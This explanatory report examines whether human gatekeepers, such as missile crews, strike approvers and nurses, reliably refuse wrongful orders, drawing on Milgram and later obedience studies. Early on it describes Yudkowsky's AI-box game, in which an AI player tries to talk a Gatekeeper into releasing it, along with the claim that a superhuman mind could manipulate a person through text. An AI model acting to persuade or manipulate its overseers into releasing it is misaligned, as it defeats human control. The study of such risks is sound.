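# Whether people can reliably refuse to press the button: obedience, persuasion, coercion and human gatekeepers

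## What a gatekeeper is and what can move one to act

A *gatekeeper* is a person who must agree before a high-stakes action can happen. A crew must turn its keys before a nuclear missile can launch, for example, and an air strike may need one officer's approval. Governments rely a good deal on such people. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* recalls that in November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping endorsed the principle that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Two years later, Donald Trump and Xi agreed more broadly that no major military operation should start without a human involved, according to the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Such principles protect people only if the human involved would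 sometimes refuse. Social psychology, philosophy, history and AI research each offer some evidence on how often people refuse when a leader or an AI system urges them to act, and on what makes refusal more or less likely.

### Three gates

The most familiar gatekeeper is the officer told to launch a missile. *Launching Missiles*, from the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force, describes how the crew hears an alarm and then a coded message over the loudspeakers. The two crew members check that the message is genuine, unlock a small red safe, take out two keys and turn them at the same time. The key switches are 12 feet apart, so one person cannot turn both. Turning the keys sends what the Air Force calls a launch vote. A Minuteman III, the missile now in American silos, needs votes from two separate crews, as Wiese explains in *The myth of the big red button*. One crew therefore cannot launch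 on its own, but other crews can override a crew that tries to block an authorised launch. An officer who refuses withholds only one vote, so the missile may still launch.

An operator whose AI system recommends a strike is a different sort of gatekeeper. During the war between the United States and Iran earlier in 2026, the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that runs Anthropic's AI model Claude, helped generate and rank targets, according to War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*. Arab News' *As AI enters warfare, who is responsible when machines get it wrong?* quotes the American commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, as saying that AI tools had cut work of hours or days to seconds and that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot. But witnesses told Congress that September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control, according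 to Oliverio (2026) in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

Another kind of gatekeeper is a guard whose captive, human or not, asks to be released. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, made this into a game in which one player acts as an AI confined to a computer and the other as its "Gatekeeper". They communicate only by text, and the AI player wins only if the Gatekeeper voluntarily decides to let the AI out. The Gatekeeper has to talk with the AI for an agreed minimum time and may not turn away from the terminal and listen to music. Yudkowsky meant the rules to reflect the strong claim that a mind well beyond the human level could take over a human mind through a text-only terminal.

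### Wrongful presses and wrongful refusals

To *press* is to take or approve the action that the gatekeeper guards, whether or not there is a real button. A *wrongful press* is a press when the action should not have happened. A *wrongful refusal* is a refusal when the action should have happened. Neither term implies blame. If an enemy forges a launch order so well that it passes every check, the missile crew that turns its keys commits a wrongful press, though few people would hold the crew at fault.

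A gatekeeper can fail by refusing a valid order as well as by pressing the button wrongly, so the most stubborn gatekeeper is not necessarily the best. The political scientist Peter Feaver (2017) told the US Senate in *Use of Nuclear Weapons Authority* that nuclear command faces an "always/never dilemma". The weapons must never go off by accident or without authority, but they must always be available on a valid order, because an adversary who believes that a first strike could leave them unusable has a reason to strike first. Feaver distinguishes a system that fails safe from one that would "fail impotent", and holds that a design too prone to the latter could make nuclear war more likely. Someone who thinks no nuclear launch could ever be right will not count any refusal to launch as wrongful. That is an argument for dismantling the missiles, though, and a state that keeps them for deterrence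 needs its enemies to expect valid launch orders to be carried out.

A gatekeeper's contribution is the difference between how often they press the button when the action should happen and how often they press it when it should not. That difference is zero for a person who always presses and for a person who always refuses, so the first could be replaced more cheaply by unrestricted access and the second by a permanent block. Counting correct decisions can hide this. If 99 of every 100 requests should be refused, a person who refuses them all is right 99 times without distinguishing good requests from bad ones.

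Measures that reduce one kind of error tend to increase the other. The Air Force screens missile crews through its Personnel Reliability Program, which, Wiese writes, screens out both people more likely to attempt a launch without the president's order and people less likely to turn their keys when ordered. Removing reluctant officers reduces wrongful refusals, but it probably reduces rightful ones too, since an officer who would refuse a genuine but monstrous order may look, beforehand, much like one who would refuse any order. "Reliability" in the programme's name partly means willingness to launch when ordered. Feaver wants more than willingness. He told the senators that engineers could have taken people out of the launch sequence decades ago, but that every generation of leaders has thought this foolhardy because people, though they bring risks of their own, can also catch mistakes.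 The armed forces train their members to refuse illegal orders, but Feaver leaves open whether those down the chain would recognise an authenticated order as legal.

### Five routes to a press

Suppose the gatekeeper is a dam operator who, alone on the night shift, can open the sluices and flood a valley where people live. The flood does the same damage whatever leads the operator to open them, but a safeguard against one cause may not work against another.

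*Obedience* is doing what an authority orders because the authority ordered it, and *authority* is a standing that leads people to treat someone's instruction as a reason to act, whatever its content. Suppose the duty director telephones and says to open the sluices, giving no reason and making no threat. The operator has no special regard for the director and no opinion about the water level, but opens the sluices because the director is the person who gives such orders. In the seventeenth century, Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* distinguished a command, which expects no reason beyond the speaker's will, from counsel, which comes with reasons. Legal philosophers now call the reason that a command supplies "content-independent", meaning here that the operator would have given the same weight to an order to keep the sluices shut. Some philosophers doubt that people who think for themselves could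 ever be justified in setting aside the character of an act in this way. The doubt has particular force for a gatekeeper whose whole job is to judge the act. A missile crew's formal task is narrower, since the crew mainly checks whether the order is genuine.

In *coercion*, someone gets the operator to act by threatening to make the operator worse off for refusing. For example, a stranger rings the control room and says that he is holding the operator's daughter. He has no authority at the dam and makes no argument about the water. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, coercion is both a technique that one party uses and a kind of reason for which the other party acts. An offer, unlike a threat, proposes to make someone better off. Telling the two apart requires a baseline, which is the situation the person would otherwise have been in. "Open the sluices and you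 will keep your job" is a threat if the operator would have kept the job anyway, even though it is worded as an offer. A plain bribe is not coercion, because turning it down leaves the person no worse off. A soldier who fires only for fear of a court martial is coerced, even if the order and the court are both lawful.

An engineer with no rank at the dam may get the same result by phoning the operator with figures showing that, unless the sluices open now, the wall will burst before morning and kill far more people. The operator checks the reasoning, comes to believe it and presses. This is *persuasion*, changing what someone believes or does by communication, without threats. The definition is deliberately wide and includes even bribes, since offering money is not a threat. It would still be persuasion if the engineer had invented the figures or made the operator feel guilty for hesitating.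 Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from both coercion and rational persuasion, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* treats it as an open question whether everything between those two is manipulation. This report uses one term for both honest and dishonest persuasion because a gatekeeper often cannot tell them apart.

*Automation bias* is following a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. For example, an operator opens the sluices because the monitoring software shows "release recommended", without glancing at a mechanical gauge on the same desk that shows a normal water level. No one has ordered or persuaded the operator to do it. Psychologists call acting on a machine's wrong advice a commission error. In an omission error, the person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. This can also lead someone to press the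 button, as when targeting software raises no warning about a clinic beside the target and the operator approves the strike without looking at the map. Trust that matches a machine's record is not a bias, so an operator who follows software that has been right far more often than the gauge is acting sensibly, even when the software turns out to be wrong.

The remaining route needs no message on the night. The operator belongs to a movement whose founder has long taught that the valley is corrupt and that the waters must cover it. The operator has friends there and privately thinks the flood would be cruel, but puts the cause first. *Devotion* is a commitment to a leader or cause strong enough that its demands outweigh a member's own judgement. The definition draws on the anthropologist Scott Atran's *The Devoted Actor* (2016), which describes people unconditionally committed to sacred causes,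 who act regardless of the risks and rewards they could rationally expect. A later essay by Atran describes such people as fused to one another and to their group. But a guard devoted to keeping the gate shut might be very hard to coerce, because threats work by changing the consequences of a choice.

Real cases usually combine several of these pressures. Suppose the founder of the movement is also the director of the dam, has had disobedient members beaten, and is a persuasive speaker. The founder comes into the control room, explains why the flood will save more lives than it takes, and tells the operator to open the sluices, and the operator obeys. One way to identify the cause is to remove each pressure in turn and ask whether the operator would still have obeyed. Fear and admiration may each have been enough alone. If so, neither a rule protecting operators from punishment nor a good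 rebuttal of the founder's argument would have changed the outcome on its own. The pressures can also strengthen each other, since fear can make an argument more persuasive by keeping people from answering it.

Theorists disagree about whether authority can mix with the other routes. The political theorist Hannah Arendt argues in *What Is Authority?* that authority has already failed when force is used, and that argument suspends it, because argument presupposes equals. Others count threats and arguments as ways of exercising authority. The dispute matters less if the label describes the gatekeeper's reason for acting rather than the person applying the pressure. A general can order, threaten and argue within a minute, and soldiers in the same room may fire for different reasons.

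### What "reliably" can mean

Reliable refusal can mean that most gatekeepers would refuse a given wrongful request. In a stricter sense, it means that wrongful requests are refused every time, over a career or across a whole force. An operator who approves strikes all day needs this stricter reliability much more than a missile officer who may never receive a real order, because even a small chance of giving way on each request adds up over many requests.

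An even stricter standard is to refuse reliably when an opponent chooses whom to approach, when, and with what story. Computer security has long treated this as a separate problem. Anderson and Needham's *Programming Satan's Computer* discusses the short exchanges of messages, often only two to five, that computers use to identify users and authenticate transactions. These look easy to get right, yet researchers keep finding faults in well-known ones years after publication, because a hostile party can alter the messages at will. Bruce Schneier's foreword to Ross Anderson's *Security Engineering* contrasts software that survives random faults, which he calls Murphy's computer, with software that survives an intelligent adversary who repeatedly tries to make it fail at the worst time. Human gatekeepers also face both random errors and deliberate attacks. A forged order that arrives by chance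 would probably reach an average officer on an average day, whereas an opponent can pick an officer who is in debt and has not slept.

An experiment that measures how often people usually refuse doesn't show whether they would withstand repeated requests, or an opponent who chooses whom to ask, when and how. Suppose an experimenter makes one wrongful request to each of 1,000 volunteers, and 900 refuse. Perhaps 900 of them would always refuse and 100 would always give in, or perhaps all 1,000 are alike and each refuses nine times in ten. Both would produce the same 90 per cent result. Under repeated requests, though, the steady 900 would never give in, while nearly everyone in the uniform group eventually would. An opponent who could recognise the pliable 100 would need to ask only one of them, once. In the uniform group no one is easier to persuade than anyone else, but if the nine in ten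 is an average over good nights and bad, the opponent may succeed by choosing a bad night. To tell these possibilities apart, the experimenter would have to ask the same people many times, and then let someone who is trying to make them give in choose the person, moment and script.

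## What the obedience experiments found

The best-known measurements of how often people refuse an order come from Stanley Milgram, a social psychologist at Yale University. Between August 1961 and May 1962, Milgram asked 780 people to give another person what looked like dangerous electric shocks. In the most famous version, about two-thirds continued to the last switch. For human gatekeepers, the variation between versions matters more than that figure. Milgram ran 23 versions, and in the 21 where going to the end counted as obeying, the share who did so ranged from 1 in 40 to 37 in 40.

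### Milgram's procedure

Participants received $4.50 for joining what they thought was a study of memory and learning. Each met an actor posing as a second volunteer, and the two drew lots to decide who would be the "teacher" and who the "learner" (Russell, 2024, *Stanley Milgram's Obedience Studies*). Milgram had rigged the draw so that the real participant always became the teacher. The experimenter, another actor, strapped the learner into a chair in the next room and then sat the teacher in front of a shock generator. Its 30 switches rose from 15 to 450 volts in 15-volt steps, with labels from "Slight Shock" through "Danger: Severe Shock" to "XXX". The learner received no shocks, but each teacher first felt a real 45-volt shock as a sample.

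The teacher tested the learner's memory for pairs of words and had to press the next higher switch after each wrong answer. The learner's reactions came from a tape. In the version that became Milgram's standard, the learner mentioned a mild heart condition at the start, complained about it at 150 volts and demanded to be let out. The learner refused to answer any more questions at 300 volts and fell silent after 345 volts. The experimenter told the teacher to treat silence as a wrong answer and carry on.

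If the teacher hesitated, the experimenter had four increasingly forceful prods to use in order. The experimenter first said "Please continue," then that the experiment required the teacher to continue, then that continuing was absolutely essential, and finally "You have no other choice, you must go on." The experimenter also had two prods for specific worries, such as an assurance that the shocks caused no permanent tissue damage. In principle, the session ended if the teacher still refused after the fourth prod. Milgram classed as obedient anyone who pressed the 450-volt switch three times, whatever their reason.

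That way of counting is lenient, because someone who gave 29 shocks and stopped at 435 volts counts as having refused. In his first paper on the experiments, published in 1963, Milgram reported that none of the 40 people in the first version stopped before 300 volts. At a real gate, where one press may be enough, all 40 would have failed. But the early switches seemed to do little harm, and each later one was only slightly worse than the last. A gatekeeper who gets a single request for something terrible, without that gradual build-up, might refuse more readily.

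### From 1 in 40 to 37 in 40

Milgram's book left out some versions of his experiment, and textbooks usually discuss only a few. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, used the handwritten data sheets in the Yale archive to count the people who reached 450 volts in every version. They excluded two versions in which obeying the experimenter meant stopping. Of the 740 people in the other 21 versions, 323 (43.6 per cent) went to the end. In their baseline version, where the teacher could hear the learner through the wall and the learner had not mentioned heart trouble at the start, 25 of 40 went to the end. The familiar figure of 65 per cent is 26 of 40, which Milgram got in two other versions, one in which the learner did not cry out and one in which the learner mentioned heart trouble.

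| What happened in this version | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Another "teacher" worked the switches while the participant read out the words | 37 of 40 |
| Two fellow teachers urged the participant to obey | 29 of 40 |
| The learner mentioned heart trouble | 26 of 40 |
| Baseline: the learner was heard but not seen | 25 of 40 |
| As with heart trouble, but in a dingy office in Bridgeport, not at Yale | 19 of 40 |
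| The learner sat in the same room | 16 of 40 |
| The participant held the learner's hand to the shock plate | 12 of 40 |
| The experimenter left, leaving a phone number | 9 of 40 |
| Two experimenters gave conflicting directions | 4 of 20 |
| The learner was a friend or relative | 3 of 20 |
| Two fellow teachers refused to go on | 4 of 40 |
| The participant chose the shock level | 1 of 40 |

The pooled 43.6 per cent is an average over the versions Milgram happened to run, so it does not estimate how often people obey harmful orders in general. It would be lower if he had run more versions with the learner in the same room.

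Milgram adjusted the design until it gave a high but not total rate of obedience, so the baseline rate reflects his choices. Russell recounts that in a pilot in July 1961, teachers could neither see nor hear the learner, and nearly all of them continued to the end. That left no room to measure differences between people, so for the first official version Milgram had the learner kick the wall at 300 and 315 volts. Comparisons between versions are therefore better evidence than any single rate, although even these are rough with groups of 20 or 40 people.

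The baseline does show that people predict this behaviour badly. Psychiatrists who read a description of the experiment expected about one participant in a thousand to reach 450 volts, but the true rate was some 500 times higher. Predictions of how firm a gatekeeper will be may be similarly unreliable, whether they come from experts or from the gatekeeper.

### Which features of the situation mattered

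Haslam and colleagues coded each version for 14 features, then used logistic regression to estimate how much each feature changed the odds of obedience when the others stayed the same. Eight features had a reliable effect.

Whether the experimenter ordered the shocks to increase had the largest effect. In the three versions without such an order, only 12 of 100 people went to 450 volts. In one of them, two fellow teachers working for Milgram kept proposing a higher shock, but the group had to give the lowest of the three proposals, so the participant could always hold the level down. Only 7 of 40 let it rise to 450 volts. Most participants, then, did not want to hurt the learner and did so only when instructed.

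Obedience also depended on consistent instructions. When one experimenter said to stop and another said to go on, only 4 of 20 participants continued to the end. An experimenter could also get people to stop. In one of the versions that Haslam and colleagues left out of the pooled figure, the experimenter called for a halt while the learner insisted on continuing, and all 20 participants stopped.

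Participants obeyed less when the experimenter was farther away. With the experimenter out of the room, 9 of 40 finished in one version and 15 of 40 in another, where the experimenter had left recorded instructions. Researchers at SWPS University in Poland who revisited Milgram's study also concluded that people obey more when the experimenter is present, according to Medical Xpress' *Authority's physical proximity means greater obedience* (2024).

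Three of the features concern the victim. Obedience fell as the learner came nearer, from 26 of 40 when the participant heard no cries to 12 of 40 when the participant had to hold the learner's hand in place. It fell further when the participant knew the learner. Milgram privately thought this version was as powerful a demonstration of disobedience as one could find, but he never published it. Russell thinks this was probably because he feared critics of his ethics. Obedience was highest when the participant only read out the words and someone else pressed the switch. An officer who approves a strike that others carry out is in a somewhat similar position.

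Other teachers influenced participants more by refusing to go on than by urging them to obey. When two teachers refused, only 4 of 40 participants finished. When two urged the participant to obey, the number who finished rose only from 25 of 40 to 29 of 40, which could be chance.

The eighth feature, the legitimacy of the authority, had the opposite effect from the one most psychologists would expect. In two versions a supposed fellow participant took over from the experimenter, and the regression associated this with more obedience. The raw rates do not show such an increase. When the experimenter had put the peer in charge, 11 of 20 obeyed, and when the peer merely suggested shock levels, 4 of 20 went along. The regression gave a different result because it adjusted for two things that reduce obedience, the experimenter's absence from the room in both versions and the lack of any order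 in the second. Haslam and colleagues warn that the finding may be unreliable because the features overlap so much. It is safer to conclude that 11 of 20 is a high rate for someone with no credentials, which should worry anyone who relies on gatekeepers to check who is giving the order.

A more general weakness of the list is that the regression cannot separate a feature that occurred in only one version from anything else peculiar to that version. This applies to peers who refused, experimenters who disagreed, a learner the participant knew, and a switch in someone else's hands. For example, in the version where 37 of 40 participants obeyed, the participant did not give the shocks directly but also sat beside a peer who gave them without objecting, and either fact could have raised the rate.

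The experimenter also departed from the script. Researchers who listened to the recordings found that he repeated, skipped and reworded prods, and made up new ones. In the early versions, Russell writes, the experimenter stopped the session after the fourth prod as planned. By the version with female participants, near the end of the series, he told one woman 26 times to continue. Women went to 450 volts as often as men (26 of 40), but they may have faced more pressure. This matters for gatekeepers because some of the participants who refused had resisted four prods and others many more.

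### Replications up to 150 volts

Ethics committees no longer allow the full procedure, so in 2009 the American psychologist Jerry Burger ran a version that stopped at 150 volts, the point at which the learner first demands to be let out. In Milgram's version in which the learner mentioned heart trouble, 33 of 40 participants went past that point, and 26 of those 33 continued to the end. Someone who continues after the demand will therefore probably go all the way, so a researcher can learn most of what matters without making participants hear the learner scream and then fall silent.

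Burger also screened out people who might react badly, cut the sample shock to 15 volts and told participants several times that they could leave and keep the money. Even so, 70 per cent were ready to go past 150 volts. Milgram's comparable figure was 82.5 per cent, and the difference could be chance, according to Uzelac and Yang in *Obedience to Authority*. In another group, participants first saw someone else refuse, but they obeyed about as often as those who had not. By contrast, only 4 in 40 obeyed in Milgram's version, although he used two refusers and Burger used one.

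Most of the recent laboratory work comes from Poland. In a study that Dariusz Doliński and colleagues published in 2017, 90 per cent of participants pressed all ten switches up to 150 volts. In *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, Grzyb and Dolinski (2025) tested whether people would be more reluctant to shock someone they had just taught. They point out that Milgram's "teachers" did no teaching and only tested and punished the learner. In their experiment, half of the 80 participants spent about eight minutes helping the learner memorise pairs of syllables, while the other half left the learner to study alone.

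Of the 40 people who only tested the learner, 36 reached 150 volts, compared with 31 of the 40 who had taught him. This difference was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with no effect or a very large one, though Grzyb and Dolinski take it as a sign of a real difference. Their evidence from the prods is stronger, because the experimenter had to urge people significantly more often if they had taught the learner. A few minutes of working together made people more hesitant, but most still went on to 150 volts.

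The sex of the person giving the orders seems to make no difference. Grzyb, Doliński and Cantarero (2025), in *Authority Knows No Gender*, had 80 people take orders from either a male or a female professor. Ninety per cent obeyed the man and 88 per cent the woman, a difference of one person in groups of 40. With so few refusals, the experiment was unlikely to detect a small effect. Another 793 people read about the situation online and imagined what they would do, and the professor's sex again made no difference. Petrova (2026), in *Female leaders command equal obedience in a modern replication*, adds that people with more sexist attitudes said they would go further under a professor of either sex. The researchers suspect that they have more respect for hierarchy in general. But what people say they would do is weak evidence here, as Milgram's psychiatrists showed.

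The Polish figure of 90 per cent and Burger's 70 per cent measure different things. Burger counted the people who were willing to continue after the learner had demanded to be released. Grzyb and Dolinski left that demand out of their script to spare participants distress, and counted everyone who pressed the tenth switch. Their participants had heard cries of pain but no request to stop.

This also limits what can be inferred about the switches past the point where the experiments stopped. If Milgram's ratio of 26 in 33 still held, about 55 per cent of Burger's participants would have gone to 450 volts. But that ratio comes from people who continued after hearing the learner demand to be released, so it cannot simply be applied to the Polish results. Elms (2009) questioned how far Burger had replicated Milgram. No modern experiment of this kind can show how many people would keep pressing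 after the learner had gone silent, which is the more relevant question for someone guarding a lethal action.

Other researchers went further and changed the kind of harm. In Wim Meeus and Quinten Raaijmakers's 1986 Dutch study, participants had to unsettle a job applicant with hurtful remarks during a test, until the applicant failed it and lost the job. Twenty-two of 24 made every remark. A French team staged the shocks as a television game show with a live audience. Scientific American's *Milgram’s Infamous Shock Studies Still Hold Lessons for Confronting Authoritarianism*, by Laura Niemi, Edouard Machery and John Doris, counts 20 replications around the world, some much closer to the original than others. High rates of obedience have thus also occurred outside Yale and after 1961.

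### Did the participants believe in the shocks?

The main objection is that many participants may have guessed that nobody was getting hurt. The psychologists Martin Orne and Charles Holland argued in 1968 that people would have known, if only vaguely, that a university would not let a volunteer come to serious harm in its laboratory. If so, Milgram measured trust in Yale more than willingness to hurt someone. Milgram replied that 80.1 per cent of participants said afterwards that they had believed the shocks were real or probably real.

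Interviews that Milgram's team secretly recorded straight after the sessions seem to favour the objection. Matthew Hollander and Jason Turowetz listened to 91 of them, according to *New analysis suggests most Milgram participants realised the “obedience experiments” were not really dangerous* (Jarrett, 2017). Of the 46 obedient participants, 72 per cent said at least once that they had thought the learner was not really being harmed. One told the experimenter, "If it was that serious you woulda stopped me." However, these participants had just gone all the way to 450 volts and were talking to the man who had told them to, so they had good reason to play down what they thought they had done.

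Perry, Brannigan and colleagues (2019), in *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram’s Obedience Experiments*, also had answers from people who had refused. They reanalysed an unpublished study by Milgram's assistant, Taketo Murata, who had compared how far people went with how much they believed they were causing pain. In 18 of the 23 versions of the experiment, people who fully believed it gave lower shocks on average than those who had doubts. The analysis used 656 questionnaires. In *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram’s experiments cast doubt on his claims* (Dolan, 2019), Perry says that believers were two and a half times more likely to defy the experimenter.

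Niemi, Machery and Doris disagree, writing in *Scientific American* that obedient and disobedient participants reported very similar levels of belief that the shocks were real. Figures in Milgram's 1974 book, *Obedience to Authority*, help explain how both sides can cite the same records. Among those who defied the experimenter, 62.5 per cent said they had fully believed in the shocks, compared with 47.9 per cent of those who obeyed. Adding participants who had some doubts but thought the shocks were probably real raises the shares to about 85 and 74 per cent and narrows the gap.

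About 44 per cent of the people who returned questionnaires had obeyed. Combined with the shares above, this implies that roughly 38 per cent of those who said they fully believed in the shocks went to 450 volts, compared with about 52 per cent of the other respondents. Doubt therefore probably made obedience easier, but many people who reported no doubts still obeyed. Both estimates depend on what people remembered or chose to admit afterwards, and someone who refused may find it easier to say "I believed it" than someone who obeyed.

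The visible distress of Milgram's participants, which Niemi and colleagues also cite as evidence of belief, does not prove that they thought the shocks were real, because people can evidently be distressed by harm they know to be fictional. In *A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments* (2006), Slater, Antley and colleagues had 34 people give shocks to a computer-generated woman in virtual reality. All of them knew that neither she nor the shocks were real. Yet among the 23 who could see and hear her, heart rates rose, 12 said they had wanted to stop, and six did stop before the last shock. All 11 who communicated with her only by text gave every shock.

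Russell accepts that many participants had doubts, but argues that this does not excuse them, because with a wall between them and the learner they could not be certain. Anyone who went on because it was probably a trick was risking another person's safety. Some participants saw it that way too. One man, whose friend was in the chair, told the experimenter that he did not believe the shocks were real. When the experimenter replied that he might as well finish, then, he answered, "I can't take that chance."

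This is a good answer to the claim that doubters did nothing wrong, but the 65 per cent figure still does not measure how many people obey when they are sure the harm is real. Someone who thinks there is one chance in ten that the learner is suffering may continue where someone who is certain would stop. The distinction matters less for gatekeepers, because they are seldom certain either. A member of a missile crew may suspect a drill, and an official may assume that somebody higher up would have stopped a disastrous order. People who reason this way will press the button on a wrongful order, just as Milgram's doubters did, but the harm they cause may be real.

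Disbelief does not seem to explain obedience, at least in the recent Polish work. Grzyb and Dolinski turned away people who knew about psychological experiments, questioned the rest afterwards, and report that no participant doubted that the shocks were real.

### Nurses and restaurant managers

In 1966 the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and colleagues published a study conducted outside the laboratory, on 22 night-duty nurses who did not know they were in an experiment. A man none of them had met telephoned each nurse, introduced himself as "Dr Smith" from the psychiatry department and told the nurse to give a patient a drug called Astroten. The dose was twice the daily maximum printed on the label, according to Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)*, and hospital rules forbade nurses to take such orders by telephone. Twenty-one of the 22 prepared the drug, a harmless dummy,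 and were on their way to the patient when an observer stopped them. When the researchers described the same situation to 12 other nurses, 10 said they would have refused.

The figure of 21 in 22 is alarming because a nurse with a medicine cabinet is a real gatekeeper, but far fewer nurses complied under different conditions. In 1977 Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson repeated the study with an excessive dose of Valium, a drug that nurses knew well. The caller used the name of a doctor on the hospital's staff, and the nurses were free to talk to colleagues. Of the 18 nurses, 16 refused to give the drug as ordered.

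Simply Psychology attributes the difference to knowledge, since nurses who understood what an overdose of Valium would do could justify their refusal to the doctor. This is plausible, but Rank and Jacobson changed several things at once, and relations between nurses and doctors may have shifted in the eleven years between the studies. Being able to ask a colleague might have been enough, even without any knowledge of the drug. The two studies do at least show that nurses may almost all obey a dangerous order under some conditions and mostly refuse under others.

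The starkest field evidence comes from a series of hoax phone calls rather than a designed study. For about a decade up to 2004, one or more men posing as police officers phoned fast-food restaurants and shops across the United States. The caller would tell the manager that an employee, usually a young woman, had stolen something and that the manager must search her on behalf of the police. In a 2005 investigation for the Louisville *Courier-Journal*, Andrew Wolfson put the number of such calls at about 70, in some 30 states. Many of the calls led to strip searches, and some led to worse abuse.

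In the best-known case, at a McDonald's in Kentucky in April 2004, an assistant manager kept an 18-year-old employee undressed in an office for hours. The caller then had the assistant manager's fiancé take over as guard, and he sexually assaulted the employee on the caller's orders. Two other men refused to take part. A cook walked away, and the abuse continued. A maintenance worker later objected so firmly that the assistant manager called her own boss, whom the caller had claimed to have on another line, and discovered the hoax.

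The caller stayed on the line, gave one specific order after another and answered every objection. This was closer to Milgram's baseline experiment than to the versions in which the experimenter left, although Milgram's results would lead one to expect much less obedience to a voice on the telephone than to a man in the room. The managers could also have stopped the orders by hanging up and ringing the police station.

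The hoaxes don't show what share of managers would obey, because nobody counted the ones who hung up. But the caller could succeed even if that share was small. If only one manager in twenty would comply, someone who called fourteen restaurants would have a better than even chance of reaching one who would.

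## Why people obey orders to do harm

Psychologists still disagree about why so many of Milgram's participants carried on. The answer affects how to choose and train gatekeepers, because a measure that addresses one reason for obeying may do nothing about another.

### Three explanations

Milgram argued in *Obedience to Authority* that people who accept an authority can slip into an *agentic state*, in which they see themselves as the instrument of another person's will, and so as not responsible for what they do. They may still care about doing the job well, but they leave the decision whether to do it to the person in charge.

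The psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher think this account portrays people as too passive. According to their theory of *engaged followership*, people do harm on request because they identify with the authority's cause and believe the harm serves it. On this view, Milgram's participants continued because they thought they were helping science.

David Kaposi, a psychologist at the Open University in Britain, suspects that many participants neither agreed with the experimenter nor cared much about his cause. They wanted to leave but were very vulnerable to what he calls, in *‘Please continue’*, the violence hidden in the experimenter's smallest utterances. The pressure was so slight that they may not have recognised it as pressure.

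A dam operator whose director phones with an order to open the sluices could obey for any of these reasons. An operator in an agentic state obeys and regards the flood as the director's doing. This operator would obey any director, but might refuse if something made them feel that they were causing the flood themselves. An engaged follower obeys because they believe in the director's goal, and may even be proud of obeying, but would refuse a director who seemed to have betrayed that goal. A trapped operator says the order is wrong, but the director calmly repeats it and the operator cannot find a way to end the call. This operator might need only an easy way out in order to refuse. Different people may obey for different reasons, so evidence for one explanation does not rule out the others.

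### Do orders make people feel less responsible?

Asking people afterwards is a weak test of the agentic state, because someone who has just hurt another person on instructions has a motive to say it was not their doing. Emilie Caspar, a psychologist at Ghent University, has developed a less direct test.

In Caspar's experiments, two volunteers usually take turns as "agent" and "victim". Both consent knowing what will happen, and the experimenter first adjusts the electric shock to a level that each finds mildly painful. In the later versions, the agent sits in a separate room, watches the victim's hand on live video and hears an order through headphones on every trial, either to give a shock or to withhold it. The agent then presses one of two keys. The shocks are real and make the victim's hand visibly twitch, which avoids the doubts about whether Milgram's participants believed in the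 shocks, but the harm is slight and the victim has agreed to it.

Caspar uses people's perception of time to measure their sense of agency, the feeling of having made something happen. A tone follows each key press after a fraction of a second, and the agent estimates the delay. People tend to judge the gap between an action and its effect as shorter when they act voluntarily than when something else moves their finger, so Caspar treats a longer estimate as a sign of a weaker sense of agency.

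Orders do lengthen the estimates. *Obedience induces agentic shifts by increasing the perceived time between own action* (Akyüz, Marien and colleagues, 2024) reports an online repeat of a 2016 experiment by Caspar's team, in which agents could take small sums of money from a victim. In the online version, the victim was fictitious. Participants judged the delay to be about 370 milliseconds when a recording told them what to do and about 348 milliseconds when they chose for themselves. The difference was much the same whether they took the money or left it, so the measure seems to respond to being told what to do, whatever the order. That fits Milgram's idea of a general change of state, but it does not show that this change leads people to carry out harmful orders.

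One test is whether people who keep a stronger sense of agency or responsibility refuse more often. For years Caspar had too few refusals to check this. *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority* (Caspar, 2021) reports that only 27 of about 800 earlier volunteers had disobeyed. Of those, 21 did so to spare the victim, three did the opposite of whatever they were told, and three gave shocks against orders.

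Caspar then tried six new versions on 180 people, and 108 of them said they had deliberately disobeyed at least once. Those who felt more responsible refused more often, as the theory of the agentic state would predict. But they rated their responsibility after the task, so refusing may have made them feel more responsible, since someone who has just defied an order has more reason to feel that way than someone who has followed it.

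*On the cognitive mechanisms supporting prosocial disobedience in a post-genocidal context* (Caspar, Gishoma and Magalhaes de Saldanha da Gama, 2022) tested Rwandans born after the 1994 genocide, in which many civilians joined the killing. On average, the 72 tested in Rwanda refused 3.7 per cent of the orders to give a shock, and the 72 tested in Belgium refused 36.3 per cent. People who felt more responsible again refused more, as did those whose brains responded more strongly to the sight of another person's pain.

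Yet the two groups felt about equally responsible, so feelings of responsibility cannot explain why one refused ten times as often as the other. Caspar found that a questionnaire on deference to authority predicted refusal best. More than half the participants did the time-estimation task too poorly for Caspar and colleagues to use their answers, and among the rest the estimates did not predict who would refuse. The contrast between the groups also does not show how living in Belgium affects people, because those who emigrate, or whose parents did, may differ from those who stay. A white foreign researcher may also have a different kind of authority in each country.

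Tricoche, Rovai and Caspar (2024), in *When the brain says “No!”*, looked for brain activity that accompanies refusal. Nobody refused an order in pilot sessions, and participants said afterwards that they had not dared to disobey in a hospital, where the scanner was. The researchers therefore told the next 57 people that they did not have to follow the instructions. About a quarter of them refused more than 90 per cent of the orders to give a shock, while about 30 per cent refused fewer than 10 per cent.

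No brain region was more active when people refused than when they obeyed. Regions that researchers associate with understanding and feeling for other people were more active after a shock, and people with the strongest activity there tended to refuse more often on other trials. Perhaps they kept registering the victim's pain after others had stopped. But each of these regions has many functions, so it is hard to infer a particular thought or feeling from its activity. Felt agency, as measured by the time estimates, did not differ reliably between obeying and refusing an order to shock, although in an exploratory analysis, people who obeyed more of those orders gave longer estimates.

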